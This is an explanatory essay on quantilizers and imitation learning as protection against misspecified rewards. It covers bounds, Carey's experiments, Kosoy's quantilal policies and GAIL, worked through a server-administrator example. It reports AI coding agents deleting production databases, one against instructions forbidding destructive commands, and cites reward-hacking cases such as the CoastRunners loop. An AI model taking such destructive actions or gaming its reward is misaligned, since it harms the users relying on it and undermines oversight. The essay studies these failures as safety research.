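# Does matching the distribution of human behaviour give quantilizer-like safety?

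## Maximising, imitating and quantilizing: the terms and a running example

A quantilizer is an artificial agent that picks at random from the actions a human might take that score best on a stated goal. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2016 as an alternative to the maximiser, an agent that picks whatever scores highest. Stated goals leave things out, and a maximiser has no safeguard for what is missing. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without considering whether its trades will crash the market. A quantilizer instead starts with a distribution of ordinary human behaviour, keeps only the top tenth, say, by expected score, and draws its action from that. A harmful act can then be more likely than it would be with a human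 in charge, but by at most a fixed factor, which is ten for the top tenth.

Quantilizers remain mostly theoretical, but imitation learning is in everyday use. Engineers record people doing a task and train a system to behave as they did. Such a system also stays close to human behaviour, so one might hope that it offers similar protection. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) expresses this hope in terms of events. When an imitator takes over from the demonstrator (the human whose behaviour it learned), things should unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had kept acting, and an event that was unlikely before should stay unlikely. Whether this happens depends on how close the imitation is. A perfect copy of a human operator is exactly as dangerous as the operator, but trained systems are imperfect copies, and the usual ways of measuring the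 imperfection don't rule out a rare harm becoming far more than ten times as common.

### The server administrator

Suppose an agent administers a company's servers. At each step, it finds the machines in some *state*: which programs are running, how full the disks are and which staff requests are waiting. It then takes an *action*, a command typed at a terminal, and the machines move to a new state, partly by chance. An *episode* is 100 such steps, starting with the servers in working order. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Human operators have a policy too, although nobody could write it down. When a disk is full, some clear old logs, some move files elsewhere and a few ask a colleague first.

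Starting every episode with healthy servers is a simplification. Cohen and colleagues contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car, and a company that has lost its database is like the second agent. But the simplification makes it easy to talk about rates. The rate that matters here is how often human operators delete a live database, which is in one episode in a million.

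That figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, but events like it do happen. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a service that hosts software projects, was trying to repair a standby copy of the main database. The engineer meant to wipe the standby's data directory but ran the command on the main server by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that the engineer stopped the process a second or two after noticing, but around 300 GB had already been deleted. There were no nightly backups, because the backup program had been failing silently. GitLab restored the database from a snapshot that an engineer had taken by hand about six hours earlier; the latest automatic snapshot was almost 24 hours old.

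AI agents have since caused similar accidents. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted data from a customer's production database, which Replit's chief executive called unacceptable (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, and that it had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of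 cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the variable that names a user's home directory, in order to set up a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory itself. These accidents show that both people and machines can cause the harm in the example, but estimating how often it happens would also require a count of the uneventful sessions.

The GitLab case also shows why a list of forbidden commands would not capture which actions are harmful. Wiping the data directory was correct on one server and disastrous on the other. Harm depends on the state and the action together, so safety depends on how often a policy produces harmful state-action pairs.

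### Occupancy and reward

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state-action pair. In the version that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, later visits count for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(p_0 + \gamma\,p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots\bigr)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that an agent following the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, counting from 0. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives each later step less weight. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the shares over all pairs add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a deletion at the hundredth step has about 37% of the weight of one at the first.

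That discount is a little artificial for a task with a fixed end. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, has a separate version for finite trips that adds up expected visits without discounting. This version suits the server administrator example better. If an episode contains at most one deletion, human operators average one deletion per million episodes. At 100 steps per episode, that is one deletion per hundred million steps. The same harm therefore looks a hundred times rarer per step than per episode, so a claim that a rate is "tiny" should state its unit.

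A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each pair, and the *return* $J$ of a policy is the expected discounted total of those numbers, scaled by the same $(1-\gamma)$. An identity ties occupancy and return together. With $r_t$ for the expected reward at step $t$, it reads:

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(r_0 + \gamma\,r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\bigr) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The identity holds because a state-action pair earns the same reward each time it occurs, so adding the rewards pair by pair gives the same total as adding them step by step. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as an advantage of the occupancy measure, which replaces a long sum over time with a single weighted average. The identity also matters for safety. A cost is a reward with a minus sign, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected cost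 under every cost function that assigns a fixed cost to each pair, including cost functions nobody has written down.

The designers usually write down a *proxy reward*, which only approximates what they want. Suppose the administrator's proxy is the number of staff requests closed plus the amount of disk space freed. This is a fair measure of good work among human operators.

### Three agents with the same job

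A reward maximiser looks for the policy with the highest proxy return. It may learn to close requests quickly and clear out old logs, as a good operator would. It may also discover that the largest thing on the disk is the live database. Human operators delete the database once in a million episodes, but the maximiser doesn't take that rate into account. Its own deletion rate could be zero if enough requests need the database, or close to one if freeing the space adds more to the proxy return than those requests do.

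Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a sensible proxy can lead an agent to such a place because designers choose it with a certain range of behaviour in mind. In their example, a few self-driving cars move among many human drivers in a traffic simulator. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes there because the two go together under typical human driving. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the state-action pairs that some base policy visits. This definition puts almost no constraint on pairs that the base policy hardly ever reaches.

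*Another view of quantilizers*, an online note on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure tends to fail once people use it as a target), considers a proxy that is accurate on average over a base distribution of actions. Suppose operators take some action once in a million choices, and the proxy overrates it by 1,000 points. This raises the average error over human behaviour by a thousandth of a point, which no ordinary check would detect. But a maximiser searches for the highest score, and a large overestimate can produce a high score. The search therefore tends to end where the proxy is wrong, unless the proxy is also accurate at its extremes.

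*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects examples of this from games and simulations. A system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures bred for walking speed grew long legs and fell over.

An imitator learns from records of the operators at work and does not use the proxy. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, fits a model that predicts the operator's action from the recorded state. *Distribution matching* instead trains the policy until the states and actions it visits have the same distribution as the operators'. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) does this by training the policy against a second model, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the operators'. An exact imitator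 would delete a live database in one episode in a million, as the operators do. It would also free no more disk space than they do, since it copies their average sessions along with their good ones. We can infer very little from the operators' rate about how often an inexact imitator would delete a database. A hundred thousand recorded episodes would most likely contain no deletion, so the system's behaviour near that mistake depends on how it generalises from other situations.

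A quantilizer uses both the records and the proxy. In the server example, it is simplest to let it choose whole episodes. It ranks the sessions that human operators might produce by proxy return, discards the lowest nine tenths, and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to how likely the operators were to produce it. Carey places the imitator and the maximiser at opposite ends of a scale set by the fraction kept. Keeping everything reproduces the demonstrator's own distribution, and keeping a smaller and smaller top fraction approaches the best-scoring action that the demonstrator might take. Even at that limit, the quantilizer differs from an unrestricted maximiser because it cannot choose an action that no operator would ever take.

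The resulting deletion rate depends on where the deletions fall in the ranking. If they are all in the discarded part, the rate drops to zero. If they are spread evenly, it stays at one in a million. At worst, they are all in the top tenth, and the rate rises to ten in a million. The worst case is quite plausible here because the proxy includes freed disk space, and an operator who accidentally wipes the database frees a great deal of it.

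Carey ran all three kinds of agent on the same tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the maximiser leaned and fell. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, which runs up the score indefinitely. In all three tasks, the maximiser earned a high proxy reward and a low true one. The quantilizers beat the maximiser each time but did not reliably beat plain imitation. One that kept the top hundredth of the demonstrations was clearly better than the imitator at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. These were small trials with trained approximations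 of a quantilizer, and they measured average performance rather than the frequency of one-in-a-million accidents.

### Ten times the rate, or one in a hundred more

The *density ratio* of an outcome is the probability that a policy gives it divided by the probability that the demonstrator gives it. For the quantilizer above, the ratio is ten for episodes in the top tenth and zero for the others (setting aside ties at the boundary). Where the ratio never exceeds some number $k$, no event can be more than $k$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, because an event is just a collection of outcomes. That is a *multiplicative bound*. An *additive bound* limits the difference instead. With $P_\pi(E)$ for the probability of an event $E$ under the policy and $P_H(E)$ for its probability under the human operators, the two read:

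$$P_\pi(E) \le k\,P_H(E) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_\pi(E) \le P_H(E) + \varepsilon$$

With $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the additive limit is stricter than the multiplicative one for common events.

| Event in an episode | Rate under human operators | Most that "ten times" allows | Most that "one in a hundred more" allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a server | 20% | 100% | 21% |
| Deleting a live database | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 10,001 in a million |
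| A command no operator would ever type | 0 | 0 | 1% |

For a company that runs 10,000 episodes a day, the human rate means losing one database about every hundred days. Ten times that rate means losing one every ten days, while the additive bound would allow a hundred losses a day.

The additive bound is only a ceiling, and an imitator that satisfies it may never delete anything. But an $\varepsilon$ of one in a hundred is realistic. An imitator that departs from what the operators would have done in one step out of ten thousand will do so in about one episode in a hundred, and that error rate alone does not determine whether the departure is a harmless typo or a wiped disk. To hold deletions to ten in a million with an additive bound, $\varepsilon$ would have to be nine in a million, and a harm a thousand times rarer would need an $\varepsilon$ a thousand times smaller.

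## The guarantee a quantilizer gives

A quantilizer satisfies the multiplicative bound by construction for every harm, however rare. Taylor's argument for this uses a base distribution $H$, which gives each option the probability that a human operator would choose it, and a utility $U$, which scores each option. In the server example, the options are, for now, whole sessions, and the utility is the proxy return.

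### Keeping the top tenth

Let $q$ be the fraction to keep, above 0 and at most 1. Rank the sessions from the highest utility down, and draw a line at the point where the human probabilities add up to $q$. The quantilizer $Q$ then chooses session $a$ with probability

$$Q(a)=\begin{cases} H(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is above the line}\\[2pt] 1-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{b\,\text{above}}H(b) & \text{if the line runs through } a\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is below the line.}\end{cases}$$

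In the middle case, the session at the boundary gets the remaining probability. The table below shows the rule applied to invented figures with $q = 0.1$, treating all sessions of one kind as a single option.

| Kind of session | Proxy return | Share under human operators | Share under the 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator deletes the live database | 400 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Large clear-out of old backups and logs | 150 | 4% | 40% |
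| Routine clear-out, most requests closed | 60 | 56% | 59.999% |
| Files moved to another disk | 40 | 30% | 0 |
| Little done | 10 | 9.9999% | 0 |

Deletions and large clear-outs become exactly ten times as common. The line runs through the routine sessions, which become only slightly more common. No session can gain more than a factor of $1/q$, because a session above the line gets exactly $H(a)/q$, a session below it gets nothing, and the one on the line gets at most its full allowance. So $Q(a) \le H(a)/q$ everywhere. Multiplying both sides by any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, and adding up over sessions, gives the bound on expected cost:

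$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a H(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c].$$

This inequality holds even if nobody knows $c$. If losing the database costs the company $2 million, human operators cost it an expected $2 per session, and the 0.1-quantilizer costs it an expected $20 at most. The inequality also covers leaked passwords and harms that no designer has thought of.

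Exact imitation is a quantilizer with $q = 1$, so its factor is one. This makes it the safest quantilizer, but it scores no better than the operators do.

### An adversary who chooses the cost

Taylor proved that no other design with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. Suppose an agent $S$ keeps its expected cost to at most $1/q$ times the human level for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a positive cost to a single session $a$ and zero to all others, in which case the guarantee becomes $S(a) \le H(a)/q$. Since $a$ can be any session, this cap applies to every session. An agent under the cap maximises expected utility by giving the best session as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does.

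The result also has a reading as a game. The designer commits to an agent, and an adversary who knows the agent then chooses the hidden cost. The adversary has one restriction: under human behaviour the cost may not average more than some amount $\eta$ per session. This restriction stands for the belief that operators, whatever the proxy leaves out, do tolerable harm in their ordinary work. The adversary does best by loading the whole allowance onto the session that the agent has made more common by the largest factor. The agent can then count on

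$$\mathbb{E}_S[U]-\eta\,\max_a\frac{S(a)}{H(a)}.$$

If $\eta$ is two points of proxy return, the adversary can subtract two million points for a database deletion, because operators delete the database once in a million sessions. A maximiser that deletes it every time loses two million points per session, the 0.1-quantilizer loses 20, and an exact imitator loses two. If an agent ever does something that no operator would do, the ratio of the agent's probability to the operators' is infinite, and so is the possible loss.

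For a quantilizer, the largest ratio is at most $1/q$, so we can compare different values of $q$ on the sessions in the first table.

| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average proxy return | Guaranteed return if $\eta = 2$ | Guaranteed return if $\eta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact imitation) | 52.6 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| 0.6 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 57.7 |
| 0.1 | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 |
| 0.04 | 150.0 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
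| 0.01 | 150.0 | −50.0 | −350.0 |

The best choice is to keep 4% of sessions if the hidden cost is two points, and 60% if it is five. The designers can only guess $\eta$, because it depends on what they failed to write down. Going from 4% to 1% does not change the visible return, but it makes the guarantee far weaker. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, criticises quantilizers because the designer can keep adjusting a parameter in a way that seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

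*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but we have only a sample of sessions from the operators' distribution. A working quantilizer would therefore normally have to start from a learned imitator, and its factor of $1/q$ would multiply the imitator's rate of harm, which may differ from the human rate.

A further objection concerns what such an agent might build. An agent that settles for any good enough result could reach one by launching a maximiser and letting it do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the base distribution makes it a bizarre thing to do. That follows from the cap, since launching a maximiser is one more option with a human probability. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds, or improved versions of itself,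 into quantilizers. I take the two points to be compatible in one respect only:

 the cap limits how often a quantilizer builds a given successor, and places no limit on what the successor does afterwards.

### When the proxy misses benefits too

Assuming that the cost is never negative means assuming that the proxy can overrate a session but never underrate it. Carey drops this assumption and defines the true reward as the proxy plus an unstated part, $I$, which can be a harm or a benefit. Human demonstrations are adequate if $I$ averages at least $-\eta$ over them. Which agent has the best guarantee then depends on how harmful and how beneficial $I$ can be.

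Suppose hidden benefits have a ceiling, so that $I$ never exceeds some $B$, while hidden harms have no floor. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee among all strategies, but the guarantee is weaker:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U+I]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Q[U]-\frac{\eta}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,B.$$

The last term appears because operators may do more hidden harm than $\eta$ in some sessions and offset it with hidden benefits in others. A quantilizer can keep the harmful sessions and discard the beneficial ones. In the server example with $\eta = 2$, a ceiling of ten points on each session's hidden benefit lowers the 0.1-quantilizer's guarantee from 76 to −14. Keeping 60% of sessions would still guarantee 56, slightly more than exact imitation does.

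The manual snapshot that rescued GitLab's data was a benefit of this kind. Taking a snapshot uses disk space and doesn't close any staff requests, so it would slightly lower the score on the proxy in the server example. A quantilizer using that proxy would tend to discard the sessions in which operators take snapshots.

The ranking can change if hidden harms have a limit and hidden benefits do not. A maximiser is then guaranteed the highest available proxy return minus the largest possible harm, while an exact imitator is guaranteed the operators' average return minus $\eta$. Carey proves that no strategy has a better guarantee than the larger of these two. In the server example, the highest available score is 400. If well-tested backups limited the worst hidden loss to 100 points, the maximiser would be guaranteed at least 300, compared with 50.6 for the imitator. If the worst loss were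 1,000 points, the maximiser's guarantee would fall to −600 and the imitator's would be better.

If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. Any other strategy does some things more often than the operators and others less often, and an adversary can exploit the difference. Suppose that moving files to another disk has a hidden benefit of 1 million points and a large clear-out has a hidden harm of 7.5 million. Human operators move files in 30% of sessions and do a large clear-out in 4%, so the benefit and harm cancel on average. The 0.1-quantilizer never moves files and does a large clear-out in 40% of sessions, so it loses an average of 3 million points per session. Larger hidden values would make this loss arbitrarily large.

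This last theorem applies to imitation learning. A trained imitator with small errors is, in Carey's terms, one more strategy that differs from the demonstrations. Like a quantilizer, it has no guarantee unless we assume some limit on the unstated reward.

Carey also warns against methods that add an imitation reward to the proxy reward and then choose the single action with the highest total. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, the probability of a human choosing any exact action is zero. Always choosing one such action makes the density ratio infinite, so the possible loss has no limit.

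### Training quantilizers on three tasks

Carey's experiments with the car, the hopping robot and the pinball game did not test the ideal agent of the theorems. He ranked recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept a top fraction and trained a network by behavioural cloning on what remained. Each quantilizer was thus an imitator of selected demonstrations. (Drawing several samples from an imitator and keeping the best-scoring one is another way to approximate a quantilizer.)

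For the car task, Mountain Car, the experimenter played 901 episodes by hand, and the true reward was minus one for each time step. For the robot task, Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 episodes in around four hours, and the true reward combined distance covered with time spent upright. For Video Pinball, Carey took 380 games from a public collection of human play. The proxy was the game score, and the true reward was that score minus a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between the bumpers.

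The comparison covered an imitator, quantilizers that kept between a half and a hundredth of the episodes, and a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy. Each quantilizer had five training runs. In Mountain Car and Hopper, the proxy reward rose as the kept fraction fell, as expected, but there was no clear trend in Video Pinball.

These results match the theory poorly. Only Video Pinball meets the condition for a quantilizer's guarantee, because its unstated reward can never exceed zero. Yet quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation there and did best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee. It probably did well in Hopper because people who leaned the robot further forward also tended to make it hop better, so the top hundredth of episodes were good demonstrations. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too strong for the other two tasks.

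Carey names two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The agents saw only a sample of human play, and the networks only approximated the selected part of it. A hundredth of the data is only about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network trained on four episodes can depart from human play in ways that have nothing to do with $q$, and the $1/q$ bound does not cover those departures.

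### Ten ordinary steps

So far the quantilizer has chosen a whole session at once. A real administrator can't do that, because the machines respond partly by chance and the next command depends on the response. The obvious alternative is to quantilize every command: at each step, look at what operators would type in the present state and draw from the top tenth. Each command is then at most ten times as likely as it would be with a human. But a plan needs all its commands, and the factors multiply. For a plan of $T$ steps,

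$$P_Q(\text{plan})\;\le\;\frac{P_H(\text{plan})}{q^{T}}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make a ten-step plan $10^{10}$ times as likely. For example, suppose a plan consists of ten commands, each of which operators would choose about 6.3% of the time at that step. None of the commands is unusual, but operators would type all ten in order with a probability of about $10^{-12}$. If the proxy ranks each command at the top, the quantilizer chooses it 63% of the time and carries out the whole plan with a probability of about 1%. A quantilizer that chose among whole plans would carry it out with a probability of at most about $10^{-11}$. Over a session of 100 steps, the per-step limit allows a factor of $10^{100}$, which is too large to be a useful limit.

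A quantilizer's guarantee still holds over repeated choices if the choices are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harms from each. If each of a hundred unrelated decisions does at most ten times the harm of a human's decision, the total harm is also at most ten times the human total. The guarantee can fail when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. A quantilizer that keeps the top half of its options each minute makes no single trade more than twice as likely, but it could write any program of that length with certainty.

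The administrator faces a milder version of the problem even when a single command does the harm, because earlier commands determine what state the servers are in when the administrator reaches that command. A per-step quantilizer can drift into states that operators almost never see, such as a full disk with no remaining snapshots. Its probability of choosing a harmful command there can be up to ten times an operator's in the same state, and that operator might be quite likely to make things worse.

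Capping the whole session removes the problem but leaves little room for improvement. If an agent spread a factor of ten evenly over 100 steps, it could make each command only about 2.3% more likely than the operators would. It could instead use the whole factor on a few large departures and match the operators the rest of the time.

### Limiting the time in each state

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids the multiplication by quantilizing over states. It studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some "corrupt" states, such as a cleaning robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The paper's quantilizing agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's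 average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that many states have a high true reward.

Everitt and colleagues explain why sampling among high-scoring policies would not work as well. If many routes lead to a single corrupt state, most of the high-scoring policies may earn their reward there, and choosing among them at random only changes the route. In the server example, a thousand different command sequences could all delete the database. Using human behaviour as the base distribution would help, because a human would still produce one of those thousand sequences only one time in a million. Everitt and colleagues have no human in their setting and count every state equally, so they need corrupt states to be few.

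One experiment tested quantilizing agents on a grid of 25 tiles, including a corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, an ordinary reinforcement learner earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step, while the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good tile, the quantilizers earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 at three different thresholds. All three thresholds select the same two tiles, and choosing evenly between them would earn about 0.45, so the program probably did not choose evenly in that case. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there.

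Most jobs don't allow an agent to sit in one good state. Everitt and colleagues have a more general version, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. A more tractable approach keeps the human base distribution and limits how much of its time the agent spends in each state. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works in a Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The server example has this form. Write $\mu_\pi(s)$ for the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, which is its occupancy measure summed over actions, and $\mu_H(s)$ for the operators' share. The adversary now attaches a hidden penalty to states, again with an average of at most $\eta$ under human behaviour. A *quantilal* policy is one that does best against the worst such penalty, which means that it maximises

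$$J(\pi,R)-\eta\,\max_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_H(s)}.$$

The derivation repeats the argument for single choices. The adversary picks the state $s^*$ where the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the operators' is largest, and sets a penalty of $\eta/\mu_H(s^*)$ for time spent there. This penalty averages exactly $\eta$ under the operators and $\eta$ times that ratio under the agent, which is the highest average any allowed penalty can reach. If the agent spends any time in a state that operators never enter, the penalty can be arbitrarily large.

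One thing does change. An agent choosing among options can give them any probabilities it wants, but it cannot divide its time among states at will. A server reaches the state "disk cleared" only by way of somebody clearing it. Kosoy writes this as a balance condition on the occupancy measure. With $\rho_0(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$ and $T(s \mid s',a')$ for the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$,

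$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

Time spent in a state must come from episodes that start there or from moves into it, so a quantilal policy need not amount to keeping a top fraction of anything. But this condition is linear in $\mu$, and so is the requirement that the guaranteed value hold for a penalty on each state in turn. The problem is therefore a linear program, and Kosoy shows that a computer can solve it exactly in polynomial time. In each state, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability equal to its share of the occupancy there. The calculation requires the transition probabilities and the operators' share of time in every state, including those they almost never reach.

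The penalty applies to states, so the description of a state has to include whatever makes it harmful. It would have to record the last command in the deletion example, and the file that the other computer is writing in the trading example. Everitt and colleagues note that rewards that depend on actions can always be expressed as rewards on states by using a larger set of states. If the description leaves the file out, the trading agent can again cause harm through steps that each look ordinary.

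Kosoy's objective connects quantilizing to distribution matching. The largest ratio is at least one, because both sets of shares add up to one, and it equals one only when the agent divides its time exactly as the operators do. As $\eta$ grows, the best policy therefore moves towards an exact match of the operators' state occupancy. For an inexact match, the relevant measure in the formula is the largest ratio over all states (its logarithm is one of several divergences in use). Suppose operators spend one step in a hundred million in the state just after a deletion. A maximum ratio of ten lets the agent spend at most one step in ten million there. An imitator that spends one step in ten thousand there has a ratio of 10,000, even if its occupancy matches the operators' almost perfectly everywhere else.

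## Choosing what to match: actions, states or whole episodes

A quantilizer's bound applies to whatever its design limits, which is whole sessions for Taylor and time spent in each state for Kosoy. An imitator's protection likewise depends on which aspect of the operators' behaviour it is trained to match. This can be the action chosen in each situation, the occupancy measure, or the distribution of whole episodes.

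### Three kinds of equality

Behavioural cloning compares actions. If an imitator gave every command the same probability as the operators do in every situation, and the servers responded to both in the same way, their episodes would have the same distribution. For this to hold, "situation" must include everything the operators' choices depend on. Small errors can also add up. For example, if each step adds one gigabyte of logs to a disk and operators clear ten gigabytes in 10% of steps, the amount stored stays about level. If an imitator does so in only 9% of steps, its disk will hold about an extra terabyte after 10,000 steps without a reset.

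A comparison of occupancy measures would reveal this, because the imitator, unlike the operators, spends its time in states where the disk is nearly full. Laidlaw and colleagues argue similarly for comparing occupancies when a system also pursues a reward, and their tests include blood glucose control.

The most demanding comparison is between whole episodes. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that this is the comparison people who train imitators actually care about. If the episode distributions are equal, every event that can be identified from the recordings has the same probability under the imitator as under the operators, which is the guarantee of a quantilizer with $q = 1$. But the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length. With ten states and 100 steps, there are $10^{100}$ possible sequences of states.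 Ke and colleagues therefore compare average state-action distributions instead. They prove that, for a broad family of divergences, the divergence between these averages is never larger than the divergence between the episode distributions. An imitator whose episode distribution is close to the operators' therefore also has a close average state-action distribution, but the converse need not hold.

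If the operators chose each command from the current state alone, an exact match of one kind would give the others too. Ho and Ermon use an older result that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')}.$$

Matching the occupancy then determines the action probabilities in every state the operators reach, which in turn determine the distribution of episodes. In practice the match is inexact and people act partly on what they remember doing a minute ago, so the choice of training target matters.

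### Equal occupancy, equal cost

Equal occupancies give equal expected totals for any cost that adds up over steps, known or unknown. Conversely, if the expected totals are equal for every such cost, the occupancies must be equal, because a cost of one on a single state-action pair and zero everywhere else would expose any mismatch on that pair. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives this equivalence as a reason why most imitation methods aim to match occupancy.

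If the match is inexact, the imitator's expected cost per step differs from the operators' by

$$\sum_{s,a}\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_H(s,a)\bigr)\,c(s,a).$$

The occupancy error $\varepsilon$ is the total excess over all state-action pairs on which the imitator spends a larger share of its time than the operators do. If no step can cost more than $c_{\max}$, the imitator's expected cost per step exceeds the operators' by at most $\varepsilon\,c_{\max}$, which is an additive bound. An imitator that deletes the database in 1% of 100-step episodes does so on only one step in 10,000, so an occupancy error of $10^{-4}$ allows this. If the database is worth $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000 per episode, compared with $2 for the operators.

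### Training against a classifier

Ho and Ermon derived generative adversarial imitation learning from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. They proved that finding such a reward and then training a policy on it amounts to matching occupancies, exactly or approximately depending on the restrictions on the reward.

They did not want an exact match to the recordings. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, and an exact match would forbid all of them. That would rule out database deletions, but also a great many harmless commands that no one happened to type while the recorder was on. Their algorithm instead penalises mismatches smoothly, using a classifier, and repeats four steps:

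1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Adjust the classifier, a neural network $D(s,a)$ with outputs between 0 and 1, towards higher outputs on the imitator's pairs and lower outputs on the demonstrator's.
3. Treat $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward for each pair, and adjust the policy by reinforcement learning to collect more of it over the rest of the episode.
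4. Return to the first step with the new policy.

Each policy update is small because the reward estimates are noisy. The classifier also needs regular updates, since the differences it learned to detect may disappear as the policy improves. Because the reward covers the rest of the episode and not just the next action, the policy learns to avoid commands that lead to unfamiliar states. Behavioural cloning lacks this signal because it trains only on what operators did in the states they reached.

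With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best classifier is

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_\pi(s,a)+\mu_H(s,a)},$$

so the reward depends only on the density ratio between the imitator and the operators.

| Imitator's rate for a pair, relative to the operators' | Classifier output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.09 | 2.40 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 times | 0.91 | 0.095 |
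| 10,000 times | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Once the occupancies match, the reward is the same everywhere, so changing the policy would not increase it. Before that, the reward pushes the policy away from pairs it produces too often. But the reward can't fall below zero, so it hardly distinguishes a tenfold excess from a ten-thousandfold one. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on that difference, which corresponds to keeping the top tenth or the top ten-thousandth.

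Ho and Ermon tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks. They trained policies by reinforcement learning to serve as the demonstrators, so the tests involved no human behaviour. On the hardest task, making a humanoid figure move, the algorithm equalled the demonstrator at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning did better on one simpler task, reaching for a target. All these scores are averages, so a disaster in one episode out of a thousand would barely change them.

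The algorithm needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon used about as much as it had taken to train the demonstrators from a reward. For the server administrator, this would mean letting a half-trained policy repeatedly type commands, which no company would allow on its live machines. Training would have to use disposable copies. The match would then hold on the copies, but on the real servers only to the extent that they respond in the same way.

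### Later methods

Many later methods keep the loop but change how they score a mismatch. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a family of these methods in which each choice of divergence leads to a different reward formula. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers an alternative that measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

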